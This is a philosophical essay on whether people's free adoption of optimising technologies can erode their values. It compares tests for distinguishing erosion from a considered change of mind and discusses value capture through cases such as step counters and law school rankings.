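# Whether free choice of optimising technologies can erode human values

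## The claim and the terms it depends on

Value erosion is the loss or weakening of a person's or a society's values in a way that nobody can justify as learning or as a considered change of mind. The familiar causes, such as censorship, indoctrination, force and deprivation, come from outside. But people may also erode their own values through free choices. They might adopt a technology because it makes part of life easier, or agree to binding rules, and over the years stop caring about things that once mattered to them. Whether this happens, and what anyone is permitted to do about it, are questions in ethics with roots in older disputes about autonomy, self-control and paternalism.

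Suppose a man shops and cooks for his household. He thinks feeding people well is part of looking after them, and it bothers him when work gets in the way. Then his job starts taking more of his time, and he signs up for a service that plans the week's meals and delivers them ready to heat. The food is good, it costs no more than before, and he can cancel any month. Two years later he has his evenings back and still doesn't cook. He doesn't miss it, and when his sister spends a Saturday cooking for her friends, he finds it faintly silly. Did he lose something, or did he just change his mind?

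The man is invented, and real reports come close to his case without quite matching it. In *The Personal Side of Jevons Paradox in the Age of AI*, Haldar quotes a note by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who took up AI models as assistants and found himself working much harder than before. (The Jevons paradox is that people often use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. Here the resource is working time.) Rao now calls his earlier self lazy, perhaps half in jest. So his standard for a decent day's work has risen without anyone forcing him to raise it. But he doesn't say in the note whether he now cares less about anything he used to do in his slack hours, which is what would make this a case of erosion.

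### The claim

Fakepixels' *The Last Human Choice* states the worry concisely. The essay is by Tina He, a writer, designer and investor in New York. It probably dates from 2025, because Packy McCormick mentions in *Hyperlegible 001*, a podcast interview with her, that she had revived her newsletter that February after a four-year gap. She imagines a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. She challenges an assumption many people make without noticing, that people given more freedom to choose will look after what makes them human.

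Tina He concludes that agency is necessary for preserving human values but does not guarantee that they survive. People with more agency might freely choose "hyper-optimization", a life in which machines tune everything from traffic lights to calories. Or they might vote for a social credit system, which scores people's conduct and can attach rewards and penalties to the score.

That conclusion makes two independent claims. "Precondition" means that people who cannot choose cannot preserve their values, and "not a guarantee" means that people who can choose may still lose them.

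The essay also makes the second half of the claim in three different strengths, without distinguishing them. The weakest is that people with plenty of agency *may* choose systems that erode their values, which one good example would establish. But Tina He also writes that people with greater agency are "just as likely to embrace the very systems that diminish our humanity". Read literally, this means that extra agency would make no difference to the odds. She adds that where people lack a shared will to keep their values, more agency could speed up the loss. Someone could accept the weakest version and reject the other two, which would need quite different evidence.

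The essay supplies very little evidence for any version of the claim. Most of its scenes are set in an imagined future, such as the one where an architect still draws by hand while flawless machine-made plans pass through his company's servers. It gives no historical examples to support its reassurance that people have consistently chosen the unpredictable and heartfelt over technologies that flatten experience. The most ordinary anecdote in Fakepixels even counts against the claim. A friend tells the author that he wants to buy his own groceries more often, though delivery would save him time, and that he is surprised by how satisfying it is. The convenience of delivery doesn't seem to have eroded what he values. The essay is therefore useful as a statement of the claim, but the support has to come from elsewhere.

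### Agency and autonomy

Tina He takes her definition of agency from the philosopher Stephen Cave. According to Wayne (2015), in *Free to Choose*, Cave defines agency as the ability "to generate options for oneself", to choose among them, and to follow through on at least one. A tenant facing a rent rise exercises agency in this sense if they think of moving, haggling or taking in a lodger, decide on a lodger, and then find one.

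Cave was describing free will, not agency. The difference matters less than it might seem, because terms in this area often shift in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that philosophers similarly adopted Harry Frankfurt's well-known account of freedom of the will as a model of autonomy.

Cave's version has the advantage of treating agency as a matter of degree. His example is the ability to hold out for a larger reward. A chicken can resist a small treat for about six seconds if a better one is coming, while a chimpanzee can manage two minutes, and in some experiments eight. The chimpanzee therefore has options the chicken lacks. On this view self-control is part of agency, because someone who can't wait can't really choose anything that requires waiting.

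Cave's definition leaves out where a person's wants come from and whether the person ever examines them. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a chapter from a book on the ethics of algorithms, separates practical agency (making decisions, forming plans and carrying them out) from cognitive agency, which is control over one's own beliefs and values through considering them. Cave's definition is mostly about practical agency. The man with the meal service has plenty of that, since he had a problem, found an option, chose it and followed through. But he may never have asked himself whether he still thinks cooking for people is a way of caring for them. If "more agency" only means more and better options, a person could have a great deal of it and still lose a value.

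Autonomy is a more demanding idea than agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. A student who skilfully plans a legal career solely because he has never dared to want anything his father didn't want for him has agency but little autonomy. The chapter on information technology also treats agency as the broader concept, since people can act, decide and plan without governing themselves.

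### Values, preferences, technologies and schemes

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many situations. The European Social Survey (2023) gives honesty and obedience as examples because they can matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics and among friends. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist who developed this account of values, distinguishes them from attitudes, which concern particular actions, objects or situations. A preference is narrower still, a ranking of particular options at a particular time, such as wanting to take the train rather than the bus this morning.

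So if the man in the example orders in on a Tuesday, he has shown a preference for delivered food on that Tuesday and nothing more. He could do it every night for a year and still hold that feeding people is part of looking after them. To find out whether the value has gone, one would have to see how he reacts. Values are bound up with feeling, as the European Social Survey notes explain: people who prize independence get worked up when something threatens it and despair when they can't protect it. What ought to worry his family, if anything should, is that he no longer minds. (Even that isn't conclusive. People also stop minding because they have learned better, and telling the two apart takes tests of its own.)

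An optimising technology is a device or system that pushes some measured outcome as high as it can. Examples are a step counter that sets a higher target each week and a calendar program that packs in as many meetings as will fit. The technology works to raise the measured number, but the user may have cared about something the number only roughly tracks.

A restrictive scheme is an arrangement, adopted by a person or a group, that limits their own later choices. A gambler who asks the casino to bar him has adopted one. So has a town that votes for a social credit system, though that scheme also binds the people who voted against it. Restriction is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, observes that nothing in the usual accounts of autonomy stops people from deciding, after critical reflection, to take on binding obligations.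 If those accounts ruled this out, all marriage vows and monastic orders would be failures of autonomy, which seems absurd.

The last term is paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interference with another person, against their will, on the ground that the person will be better off or safer for it. Seat-belt laws are the stock example. Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) defines it slightly more broadly, as acting for someone's good *without their consent*. A doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient acts without consent, but hardly against the patient's expressed will, since the patient doesn't know there is anything to object to. Much of what a designer or regulator might do for users of a technology, such as quietly changing a default setting, looks more like withholding the diagnosis than requiring seat belts.

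### What "free" has to mean

The man who signed up for the meal service chose freely in a thin sense. A choice is free in this sense when the chooser is not forced or defrauded, has real alternatives, and has the information people ordinarily have about such things.

This thin definition requires slightly more than negative freedom, which is the absence of interference. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* illustrates the difference with a voter who uses a wheelchair and can only vote at a polling place that has stairs and no ramp. Nobody coerces this person or forbids them to vote, but voting is not a real alternative for them. The thin definition also requires less than republican freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defends. On that view, people are unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. Suppose a woman's country lets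 her vote only with her husband's permission, and he gives it. Her decision to vote meets the thin definition, but Pettit would say she isn't free, because her husband could have refused.

Thick definitions add conditions on how the chooser came to want the thing. They typically require full information, no manipulation, and reflective endorsement, meaning the person would stand behind the want after thinking it over. The chapter's own account adds to non-domination what John Christman calls "quality of agency": authentic and competently acquired beliefs and desires, an adequate range of options, and social conditions that support acting on those beliefs and desires. Its example is an addict with enough money to keep up the habit forever. Nothing outside him stands in his way, but on this account he lacks freedom in the full sense because the addiction limits him as an agent.

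Under the thick definition of free choice, the man must have known everything relevant when he signed up, including that he would stop caring about cooking for people. He must also have been free from manipulation and have endorsed the whole package on reflection. If he met these conditions, his change seems to be a considered revision of his values rather than erosion. If he didn't foresee the change, or would have recoiled from it if he had, his choice wasn't free in the thick sense. Either way, he stops being an example of free erosion because of how the terms are defined, not because of any evidence about people who use meal services.

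Some theories of autonomy reach the same result more directly. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts two approaches. One lets an autonomous person value anything, as long as they accept the values on their own. The other requires a capacity to correct one's values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones, and treats values that are clearly bad for the person's own fulfilment as a sign that autonomy is missing. A theorist who takes the second approach can infer from a bad enough outcome that the choice behind it wasn't autonomous. This approach may be right, but anyone who accepts it could never find a case in which autonomous choices eroded a person's values into ones clearly bad for their fulfilment.

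The thick conditions have gaps, so they make the claim only nearly false by definition. A person might endorse each of a hundred small steps without ever considering where they lead. Some philosophers also require less than actual endorsement. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires and required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether they do. The man with the meal service surely has that capacity, though he hasn't used it.

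From here on, "free" has the thin meaning. This leaves the claim open to evidence and is closer to how people talk, since hardly anyone picks a phone, a career or a spouse with full information. The drawback is that a choice still counts as free despite many influences short of fraud, such as a design that exploits tiredness or habit. Someone who chooses freely in this sense may therefore still have grounds for complaint.

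With the terms fixed, the claim divides into questions that need different kinds of answer. One is whether erosion happens, which is largely a matter of evidence about what people care about before and after they adopt a technology, plus a standard for what counts as loss. Another is whether agency protects against erosion, which requires comparing people who have more agency with people who have less. Finding that erosion happens would not settle this, because it could still be worse among people with less agency.

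Whether anyone may intervene is a moral question. Someone could think that free erosion is common and that agency does little to prevent it, yet still believe that nobody else should interfere. Many philosophers think autonomy ought to block paternalistic interference, as the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes. The definition of freedom matters here as well. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes a "soft" doctrine that permits interference only when the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. If "voluntary" means thickly free, nearly every case of erosion becomes a candidate for soft intervention. If it means thinly free, the doctrine does not permit interfering with the man who uses the meal service, and anyone who wants to make him cook again against his will needs a stronger argument.

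## How to tell erosion from an ordinary change of values

The man with the meal service is poorly placed to judge whether he has lost anything, because he would judge by his own values, and the dispute is about whether those have eroded. If his sister asks him today, he will say no, because he no longer values cooking. Two years ago he would probably have called the same change a loss, because he valued cooking then.

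Neither the earlier self nor the later self is always the right judge of whether a change of values was good. A man who grew up despising foreigners and then worked beside them for ten years may now hold better views, even though they would have appalled him at twenty. But a thoroughly brainwashed convert is as content with his values as anyone, so being content with a change doesn't show that it was good. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might separate good changes from bad ones. Most come from debates about autonomy or welfare, so they need some adapting before they apply to a change of values.

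### Endorsement

The simplest test goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will. Sider defines its terms in a student handout, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person's will is whichever desire actually produces action, and a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. An addict who gives in to a craving but wants the desire to abstain to be their will has an unfulfilled second-order volition. Someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on has no second-order volitions, and Frankfurt calls them a wanton.

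Adapted to values, the test counts a change as erosion if the person, on reflection, doesn't want to live by the new desires. It works well for a woman who used to read in the evenings, now scrolls through her phone, and wishes her desire to read won out more often. It also explains why the method of change alone doesn't settle whether a change is erosion. Course notes from MIT (2010) apply Frankfurt's view to hypnosis. On that view, a person who acts on a desire that a hypnotist implanted against their wishes isn't acting from free will, but a smoker who paid the hypnotist to remove the craving is.

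The first difficulty is defining what it means to identify with a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could mean acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, but an addict can do that. It could also mean approving of the desire, but people disapprove of many things in themselves that are authentic. For example, a new father's values haven't been eroded if he becomes fiercely protective and wishes he could relax.

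If manipulation or oppression can corrupt a person's desires, it can also corrupt their opinions about those desires. Those opinions then need a test of their own, which starts a regress. Frankfurt replied that the person must identify with the desire wholeheartedly, or decisively. But a skilled enough manipulator could presumably produce wholeheartedness too.

The endorsement test gets worse at detecting erosion as the loss becomes more complete. The woman with the phone fails the test because part of her still cares about reading. In five more years she may stop wishing for anything different, and she would then pass. The man with the meal service already passes because he no longer wishes for anything different.

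### The history of the change

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) points out that a person's desires can fit together perfectly and still have been instilled by someone else. Brainwashers may have conditioned a woman so severely that she lives coherently by their directives for the rest of her life. Looking only at how her attitudes fit together now would never reveal the problem, so Christman's remedy was to look at how a desire came about.

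Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions in full. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. the lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

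Being "minimally rational" requires only, roughly, that a person's beliefs don't plainly contradict each other and that her preferences aren't circular. Christman doesn't require her to be right about what is worth wanting, because he thinks that would disconnect autonomy from the judgments people actually make.

In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) sees this attention to a person's biography as Christman's crucial advance on Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. It also helps with the problem of the judge, because the judge is now the person undergoing the change, with the process in plain view, rather than only the person before it or only the person after it. She need not have reflected at the time, since the first condition covers what she would have done if she had. That matters because, as Christman concedes in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, some accounts of autonomy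 may demand more self-understanding than most people ever achieve or would want to.

Suppose a woman joined a religious community at nineteen and learns in her thirties that it kept new members short of sleep until they stopped arguing. If she recoils, the test correctly implies that something went wrong when she acquired the community's values, however sincerely she has held them since.

But someone who has been conditioned severely enough can still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman himself raises this objection to a similar theory of Robert Young's, which treats such identification as enough. Christman's own second condition is meant to exclude these cases, but it works only if we can say which influences "inhibit self-reflection", and people disagree about that in the interesting cases. Sleep deprivation clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a job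 that leaves a man too tired to think after seven in the evening does.

Mele also objects that the rationality condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. A person could have been sensible while acquiring a value but be unable to think clearly about it now. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

Gradual change also makes the history test hard to apply, because the test gives opposite results depending on whether "the process" means each step or the entire path. The man with the meal service would not have resisted the first delivery, or the fortieth, but he might well have resisted if someone had shown him the whole two years in advance. For erosion, "the process" has to mean the entire path, because otherwise any loss would pass the test if it happened in small enough steps.

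Christman argues against simply listing bad processes, such as hypnosis, conditioning, exhaustion and habit, and ignoring the person's own opinion of them. For any process thought to destroy autonomy, he suggests, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. The smoker who goes to a hypnotist is a mild example.

### Adapting to what is available

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fox to argue against the idea that justice means giving people what they want. On that view, a fox who thinks the grapes are sour loses nothing when someone keeps him away from them. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies the exclusion. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and he uses the term narrowly. LibreTexts' *The capability approach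 and adaptive preferences* explains that the adjustment is not conscious and that it relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less does not have adaptive preferences in this sense.

On this test, a change of values is erosion if the person's wants shrank to fit their options without the person choosing this. The best examples come from severe deprivation. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes a woman who put up with her husband's abuse. She thought of it as part of being a woman who depends on men and has left her own family for her husband's home. At the time, she did not have the idea that he was violating her rights. Her acceptance of the abuse is poor evidence that it did her no harm.

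Giving people back an option is a useful check on whether a preference is adaptive, but if they don't return to it, that doesn't show that all is well. The man with the meal service came to think cooking was silly when he had no time for it, much as the fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. If he had lost interest only because he was short of time, we would expect his interest to return once he got his evenings back, but it didn't. Either he learned something about cooking that he still believes, or he lost something more lasting, such as the skill to cook or the habit of noticing when people need feeding.

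The test fails because people adapt to their options all the time, often wisely. A dancer whose knee gives out may take up teaching and come to love it more than she ever loved performing. Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His criterion is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection, as the dancer endorses her love of teaching. This seems right about the dancer, but it relies on endorsement again, and the process that changed a person's values may also have shaped their reflection. Bruckner recognises that the standard of reflection must be set carefully, since almost any foolish preference can survive a little reflection and hardly anyone could meet a requirement of full information about the alternatives.

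*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues more specifically that some people who adapt make a peculiar error, changing the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. The man, for example, might say that he still believes in looking after people, and mean it, although "looking after" used to involve noticing that his daughter was off her food and now involves keeping the subscription paid up. If the phrase has lost much of its meaning in this way, his report that his values haven't changed is sincere but wrong. C. Thi Nguyen's value capture, in which a simplified outside version of a value takes over a person's reasoning, can look much the same to the person it happens to.

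### A list of goods

Perhaps the real objection in Nussbaum's example is that the woman had come to accept violence, not that she had adapted to her options. Her acceptance would seem just as wrong if it had some other cause. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, remarks that Nussbaum relies on the concept of adaptive preferences without ever giving a clear account of it. Nussbaum (2001) also holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. That judgment rests on her list of Central Human Capabilities, things people should be able to do and be, which includes bodily integrity.

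A fourth test compares the person's old and new values with a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. A change is erosion if it leads away from the goods on the list. The test doesn't depend on whether anyone is content, which is its great advantage in cases of abuse. A similar approach appeals to people who distrust wants as a measure of welfare. For instance, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes measuring value by people's durable capabilities to flourish, partly because AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create.

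A list of capabilities, though, is little help in detecting quieter kinds of erosion, because it covers what people are able to do, and the man can cook any evening he likes. A stricter list could cover what people actually do and care about. It would then count his change as erosion, but it would do the same for a monk who has given up family, property and sex after years of thought. The contents would also depend on who wrote the list, and a respectable committee in 1950 would quite possibly have included chastity.

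Jonathan Knutzen offers a way to use objective standards without dictating what people choose. In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2020), he argues against theories that define autonomy purely by structure or procedure, as Frankfurt's and Christman's do. He proposes instead that autonomy requires a capacity to recognise and respond to genuine reasons and values.

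He argues that people who satisfy the formal conditions but can't see what makes a choice good or bad are like blindfolded dart throwers. It would be odd to hold them fully responsible for missing, or to think their aim deserves strong protection from interference. He asks the reader to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. She seems to have a stronger claim to be left alone if she appreciates what is at stake than if she merely has a settled outlook of her own.

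Another argument is that formal theories treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Most theorists accept that a smoker who doesn't know that smoking is dangerous smokes less autonomously. Another smoker might know the risks but not grasp why her health matters. Knutzen thinks she is just as ignorant, and that defenders of formal theories need to explain why only the first kind of ignorance would reduce autonomy.

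His last argument is that people generally have reason to promote one another's autonomy. It is much easier to see why valuable options and the ability to appreciate them would be worth promoting than why a match between someone's higher and lower desires would be.

Knutzen leans towards a hybrid view of autonomy that combines two ideals. Being able to respond to reasons makes people responsible for their choices and gives others grounds to leave them alone, while actually responding well is an excellence that people have reason to promote. He thinks autonomy can't just mean responding correctly to reasons, since then only the virtuous would have it and no bad choice could be autonomous. He also thinks it can't just be the ability to respond, because an ability that someone never uses isn't worth very much. He presents his case as preliminary.

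He writes about autonomy, but the idea of a capacity to respond to reasons also applies fairly well to changes of value. We can ask whether the man still sees the point of what his sister does on her Saturdays. If he does, and would just rather spend his own Saturday differently, he seems to have revised his priorities. If he can't see why anyone would bother, he has probably lost an ability as well as a preference. But sometimes there is no point to see. A man who has given up astrology and now finds horoscopes baffling hasn't lost anything. So the question helps only where people already agree that the old value was worth something, which means it still relies on a short list of goods.

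### Why foresight may not help

Judging a change of values is hard after the fact, and L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why judging it beforehand often fails too. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some of those experiences also change what the person cares about. Having a first child can be one of these. Paul's more fanciful example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it's wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. You can't imagine the new life well enough to rate it, and you don't know whether to rate it by your present tastes or by the ones you would acquire. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

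Ordinary technologies are seldom that strange. The man knew well enough what eating a reheated lasagne would be like. He didn't foresee that he would stop minding, and even if he had, he would still have had to decide whose standards to use.

Richard Pettigrew takes up that question in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group and combines their verdicts in a weighted average. Leaving out uncertainty, the value of an option is

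*w*(past) × *u*(past) + *w*(present) × *u*(present) + *w*(future) × *u*(future)

where each *u* is how highly that self values the option and the weights *w* add up to one. Here are some invented scores out of ten for the man at the moment of signing up. His past self gives a life of cooking 9 and a life of deliveries 1. His present self, who is tired, gives them 7 and 3. The future self who kept cooking would give that life 7, and the future self who stopped would give his own life 8. With equal weights, cooking wins by about 7.7 to 4. Put nine-tenths of the weight on the future self and the rest on the present one, and deliveries win by 7.5 to 7.

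The method usefully makes the disagreement precise, but it assumes that one scale can measure the satisfactions of selves who care about different things, and philosophers dispute whether any scale can. A deeper problem for telling erosion from revision is that a process that reliably makes people content with less will produce future selves who give high scores, and the formula counts those scores however the contentment came about. One could give less weight to selves whose values have a bad history, but then the history, rather than the scores, would distinguish erosion from revision.

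Agnes Callard describes a change of values that both the earlier and the later self endorse. Her "aspirant" is trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she senses that something in classical music is worth caring about, though she can't yet say what. She regards her indifference as a shortcoming. If she succeeds, she will better understand what she was looking for. She will have changed her values by learning, and her earlier self would have no grounds for complaint.

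If someone aspired to a change in his values, that is good evidence that the change was learning. It is hard to imagine anyone aspiring to stop caring whether his family eats well. But the absence of aspiration proves little, because many good changes take people by surprise. A father who has always disapproved of homosexuality may change his mind in the weeks after his son comes out, without ever having aspired to.

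### Two hard cases

Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. A customer chooses two years of experiences, believes they are real while they last, and then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to *do* things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the feeling of it. But suppose a woman who cares about real friendship goes in out of curiosity. Ten years later, on her fifth break, she no longer sees why it should matter whether friends are real.

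She endorses her new outlook wholeheartedly, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Christman's is harder for her to pass. She entered with her eyes open, but the machine hides the one fact she would need in order to think about what it is doing to her, and this has inhibited her self-reflection for nearly all of those ten years. She probably couldn't make up for that in a ten-hour break, and in ten minutes it seems hopeless. The adaptation test raises no concern about her first visit, since her life outside was full of options. By the fifth break her old friends have probably moved on, and her indifference to them begins to look like the fox's. She has lost something on any list that includes real friendship, but she has done very well on a hedonist's list, which contains only pleasant experience.

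Someone who never cared about reality could enter the same machine and lose none of his values. He may be wasting his life, but only someone judging by a list of goods would treat a bad life as the same thing as an eroded value.

The contraceptive pill is a harder case because many people approve of what it did. It is a favourite example among Tsjalling Swierstra and other philosophers of technology who study "techno-moral change", the way technologies alter the moral standards by which people judge them. The pill made sex without pregnancy fairly reliable and gave women most of the control over contraception, so rules against sex before marriage lost much of their practical point. Some of these philosophers think that loosening the tie between sex and having children also made same-sex relationships easier to accept.

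According to John Danaher, a technology may change values by adding options, making existing ones easier or harder to choose, or moving power from one party in a relationship to another. Ibo van de Poel treats values as something like tools for dealing with recurring moral problems, so people have reason to change them when a technology removes an old problem or creates a new one.

A society can lose a value without anyone changing their mind, because one generation keeps it and the next never acquires it. For example, a woman who was thirty in 1955 may have always believed in chastity, while her granddaughter never has. No single person has gone through the change and can be asked about it. The granddaughter endorses her own outlook, but everyone does, so her endorsement doesn't show whether the value was eroded.

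The adaptation test gives almost the opposite result here. The pill gave people more options, so nobody had to stop wanting something they couldn't have. If either morality was a case of sour grapes, it may have been the old one, since a society in which sex outside marriage could ruin a woman had a strong incentive to treat abstinence as a virtue. The change is a serious loss by a traditional Catholic's list of goods and probably a gain by Nussbaum's.

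The history test does better. If the granddaughter hears the whole story, including the part played by a pill that drug companies sold for profit, she will most likely accept the change. Her grandmother would object that the granddaughter is a product of the change and so is bound to approve of it. That objection is fair, and it also defeated the endorsement test. But the granddaughter, unlike the woman in the tank, can give reasons that her grandmother would understand, such as what an unwanted pregnancy did to a girl's prospects in 1955, even if her grandmother doesn't think them sufficient. The change can also still be challenged. People who hold the older view can live by it, argue for it and bring up children in it, and some do. The granddaughter may come to agree with them about part of it, perhaps deciding that the new freedom also brought new pressure to have sex.

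### A working criterion

The two cases suggest that no test is reliable on its own, but that a person's acceptance of a change counts for much more when they know how it happened and could still reverse it. This gives three questions to ask about any alleged erosion.

1. How did the change come about? Experience of the valued thing, argument, and deliberate effort all count in favour of learning. It counts towards erosion if the value faded for reasons that had nothing to do with its worth, such as fatigue or a subscription that nobody got round to cancelling.
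2. Can the person still revise it? This requires the old option to exist at a bearable cost, the person to have the skills to take it up, and, following Knutzen, the person to be able to see what others find in it.
3. Would the person accept the history of the change, if they heard the whole of it and had time and freedom to think?

The change is erosion if all three answers are bad and an ordinary change of values if all three are good. Mixed answers are common, and the questions don't matter equally. A "no" to the third is the strongest available evidence of erosion, because it comes from the person whose values they are. A "yes" counts for less when the answer to the second is bad, since someone who can no longer see what a value was for is not well placed to accept its loss. For a society, its members answer the questions, and they may well disagree.

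The criterion has two drawbacks. It doesn't test whether the resulting values are good, so if someone became cruel through long and careful thought, it would count that as an ordinary change of values. It also doesn't count Nussbaum's example as erosion, because the woman had never thought of herself as having rights and so had no such value to lose. She suffered another kind of injustice, and whether outsiders should act on their own judgment in a case like hers is a separate question.

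The man with the meal service drifted into his new values, which is evidence of erosion. He can go back to cooking if he still remembers how and can still see why anyone would. Nobody has yet described the last two years to him in full and asked what he thinks of the change.

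## How a measurement can replace the value it stands for

People often track something they care about by measuring part of it. A man who wants to be healthy counts his steps, and a student who wants to learn watches her grades. C. Thi Nguyen, the University of Utah philosopher who developed the idea of value capture, argues that people sometimes start to pursue the number instead of what it stood for.

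Nguyen (2024) begins *Value Capture* with a relative who had planned a long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends were wearing Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they called off dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer than their other goals, and that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

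This is a second-hand anecdote, and John and Shelley may simply have disliked opera. But it illustrates the three conditions in Nguyen's definition. The person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, such as a wish to be fit and to enjoy old friends. Their surroundings, often an institution, then present an explicit version of a value, usually simplified or numerical. This version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they use it exactly as they found it.

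Capture can be voluntary, and even deliberate. Brainwashing would count, but so would buying a Fitbit in the hope that its targets will motivate you to exercise when willpower isn't enough. Nguyen thinks many buyers want this and roughly understand how it works, so capture could happen even when a choice is free in more than a minimal sense. He compares the buyer's consent to clicking "accept" on a phone's licence agreement. The buyer does consent, but to the whole package at once, with no say over what counts as a step.

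### Replacement, shortcuts and application

Sometimes a metric replaces a settled value. A reporter might join a local paper to keep an eye on the council and, ten years later, care mainly about page views. In other cases the person hasn't formed a value yet. A nineteen-year-old with no clear idea of what he wants from university may adopt his grade average as the answer instead of working one out. Nguyen counts this as capture too. It isn't clearly erosion, because the student had no developed value to lose. But if every new class does the same, the value could still fade from one generation to the next, as chastity did after the pill.

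Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe them as before but judge success by the metric. An academic might say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but come to judge her articles by their citations and write more articles like the highly cited ones. Nguyen suspects application capture is as common as wholesale capture, though he gives no figures. It must also be much harder to detect. Surveying the academic's values every five years would show no change, so a researcher would have to find out what she counts as doing well.

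### The law school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from American law schools. In 1990 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them every year, and the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder later studied the effects. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (Russell Sage Foundation, 2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators.

Before the rankings, law school applicants relied mostly on word of mouth, advisers and a few guidebooks that described schools in prose, according to Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006). In Nguyen's account, some schools leaned towards research, some towards corporate law and some towards helping the local community, so choosing a school made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most applicants took it for granted that they should get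 into the "best" school, meaning the one ranked highest.

In the years Sauder and Lancaster studied, the list measured a fairly narrow set of things and gave schools no credit for serving their neighbourhoods. Its formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to the opinions of academics and other professionals, 25 per cent to selectivity, 20 per cent to graduates' success in finding jobs and 15 per cent to faculty resources.

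Sauder and Lancaster compared each school with itself over time, using data from 1996 to 2003. A school in the top 50 received nearly 19 more applications for each place it rose, and the share of its admitted students who enrolled went up by about 0.18 percentage points. About 68 per cent of the ranked schools changed places in a given year. Many of these changes meant very little because schools in the middle of the field had almost identical scores, so applicants were reacting partly to noise.

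These numbers show that rankings affected what applicants did, but not whether rankings changed what they cared about. Someone who wants to reform immigration law might sensibly prefer a higher-ranked school because it will give her more influence later. Nguyen uses her as an example of someone whose values have not been captured, because she would trade some prestige for a school that taught activism better. Another applicant might just want to attend the highest-ranked school possible. Both might apply to a school that had just risen from 30th to 20th.

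The evidence for a deeper change comes from what applicants said. Nguyen reports that Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that a majority seemed to care about the rankings directly. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, applicants also came to treat the rankings as expressions of their own abilities. Incentives don't easily explain that, since the prospect of a better job is no reason to feel less able. But people who post on admissions forums are probably more preoccupied with rank than most applicants, and these studies have no comparable record of what applicants said in 1985. Applicants may have chased prestige then too, relying on rumour instead of a list. Nguyen calls the existence of value capture well documented. For law students, the change in behaviour is well documented, but the change in values is a plausible interpretation of that behaviour.

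The schools also changed, mostly because of incentives. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) reports on 140 long interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff. Many administrators despised the rankings but chased them anyway, because applicants, employers and alumni used them. Schools spent more on marketing to raise their reputation scores and gave more merit scholarships to students whose test results would help. Some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to improve the job figures. Deans could lose their posts if the numbers fell, and *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al Qaeda To Attack U.S. News* (Above the Law, 2016) describes one dean who hoped that al-Qaeda "would go after U.S. News". That dean had clearly not adopted the magazine's values. Without the penalties, the dean would presumably stop chasing rank, while an applicant who had come to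 value the ranking itself would still care about it.

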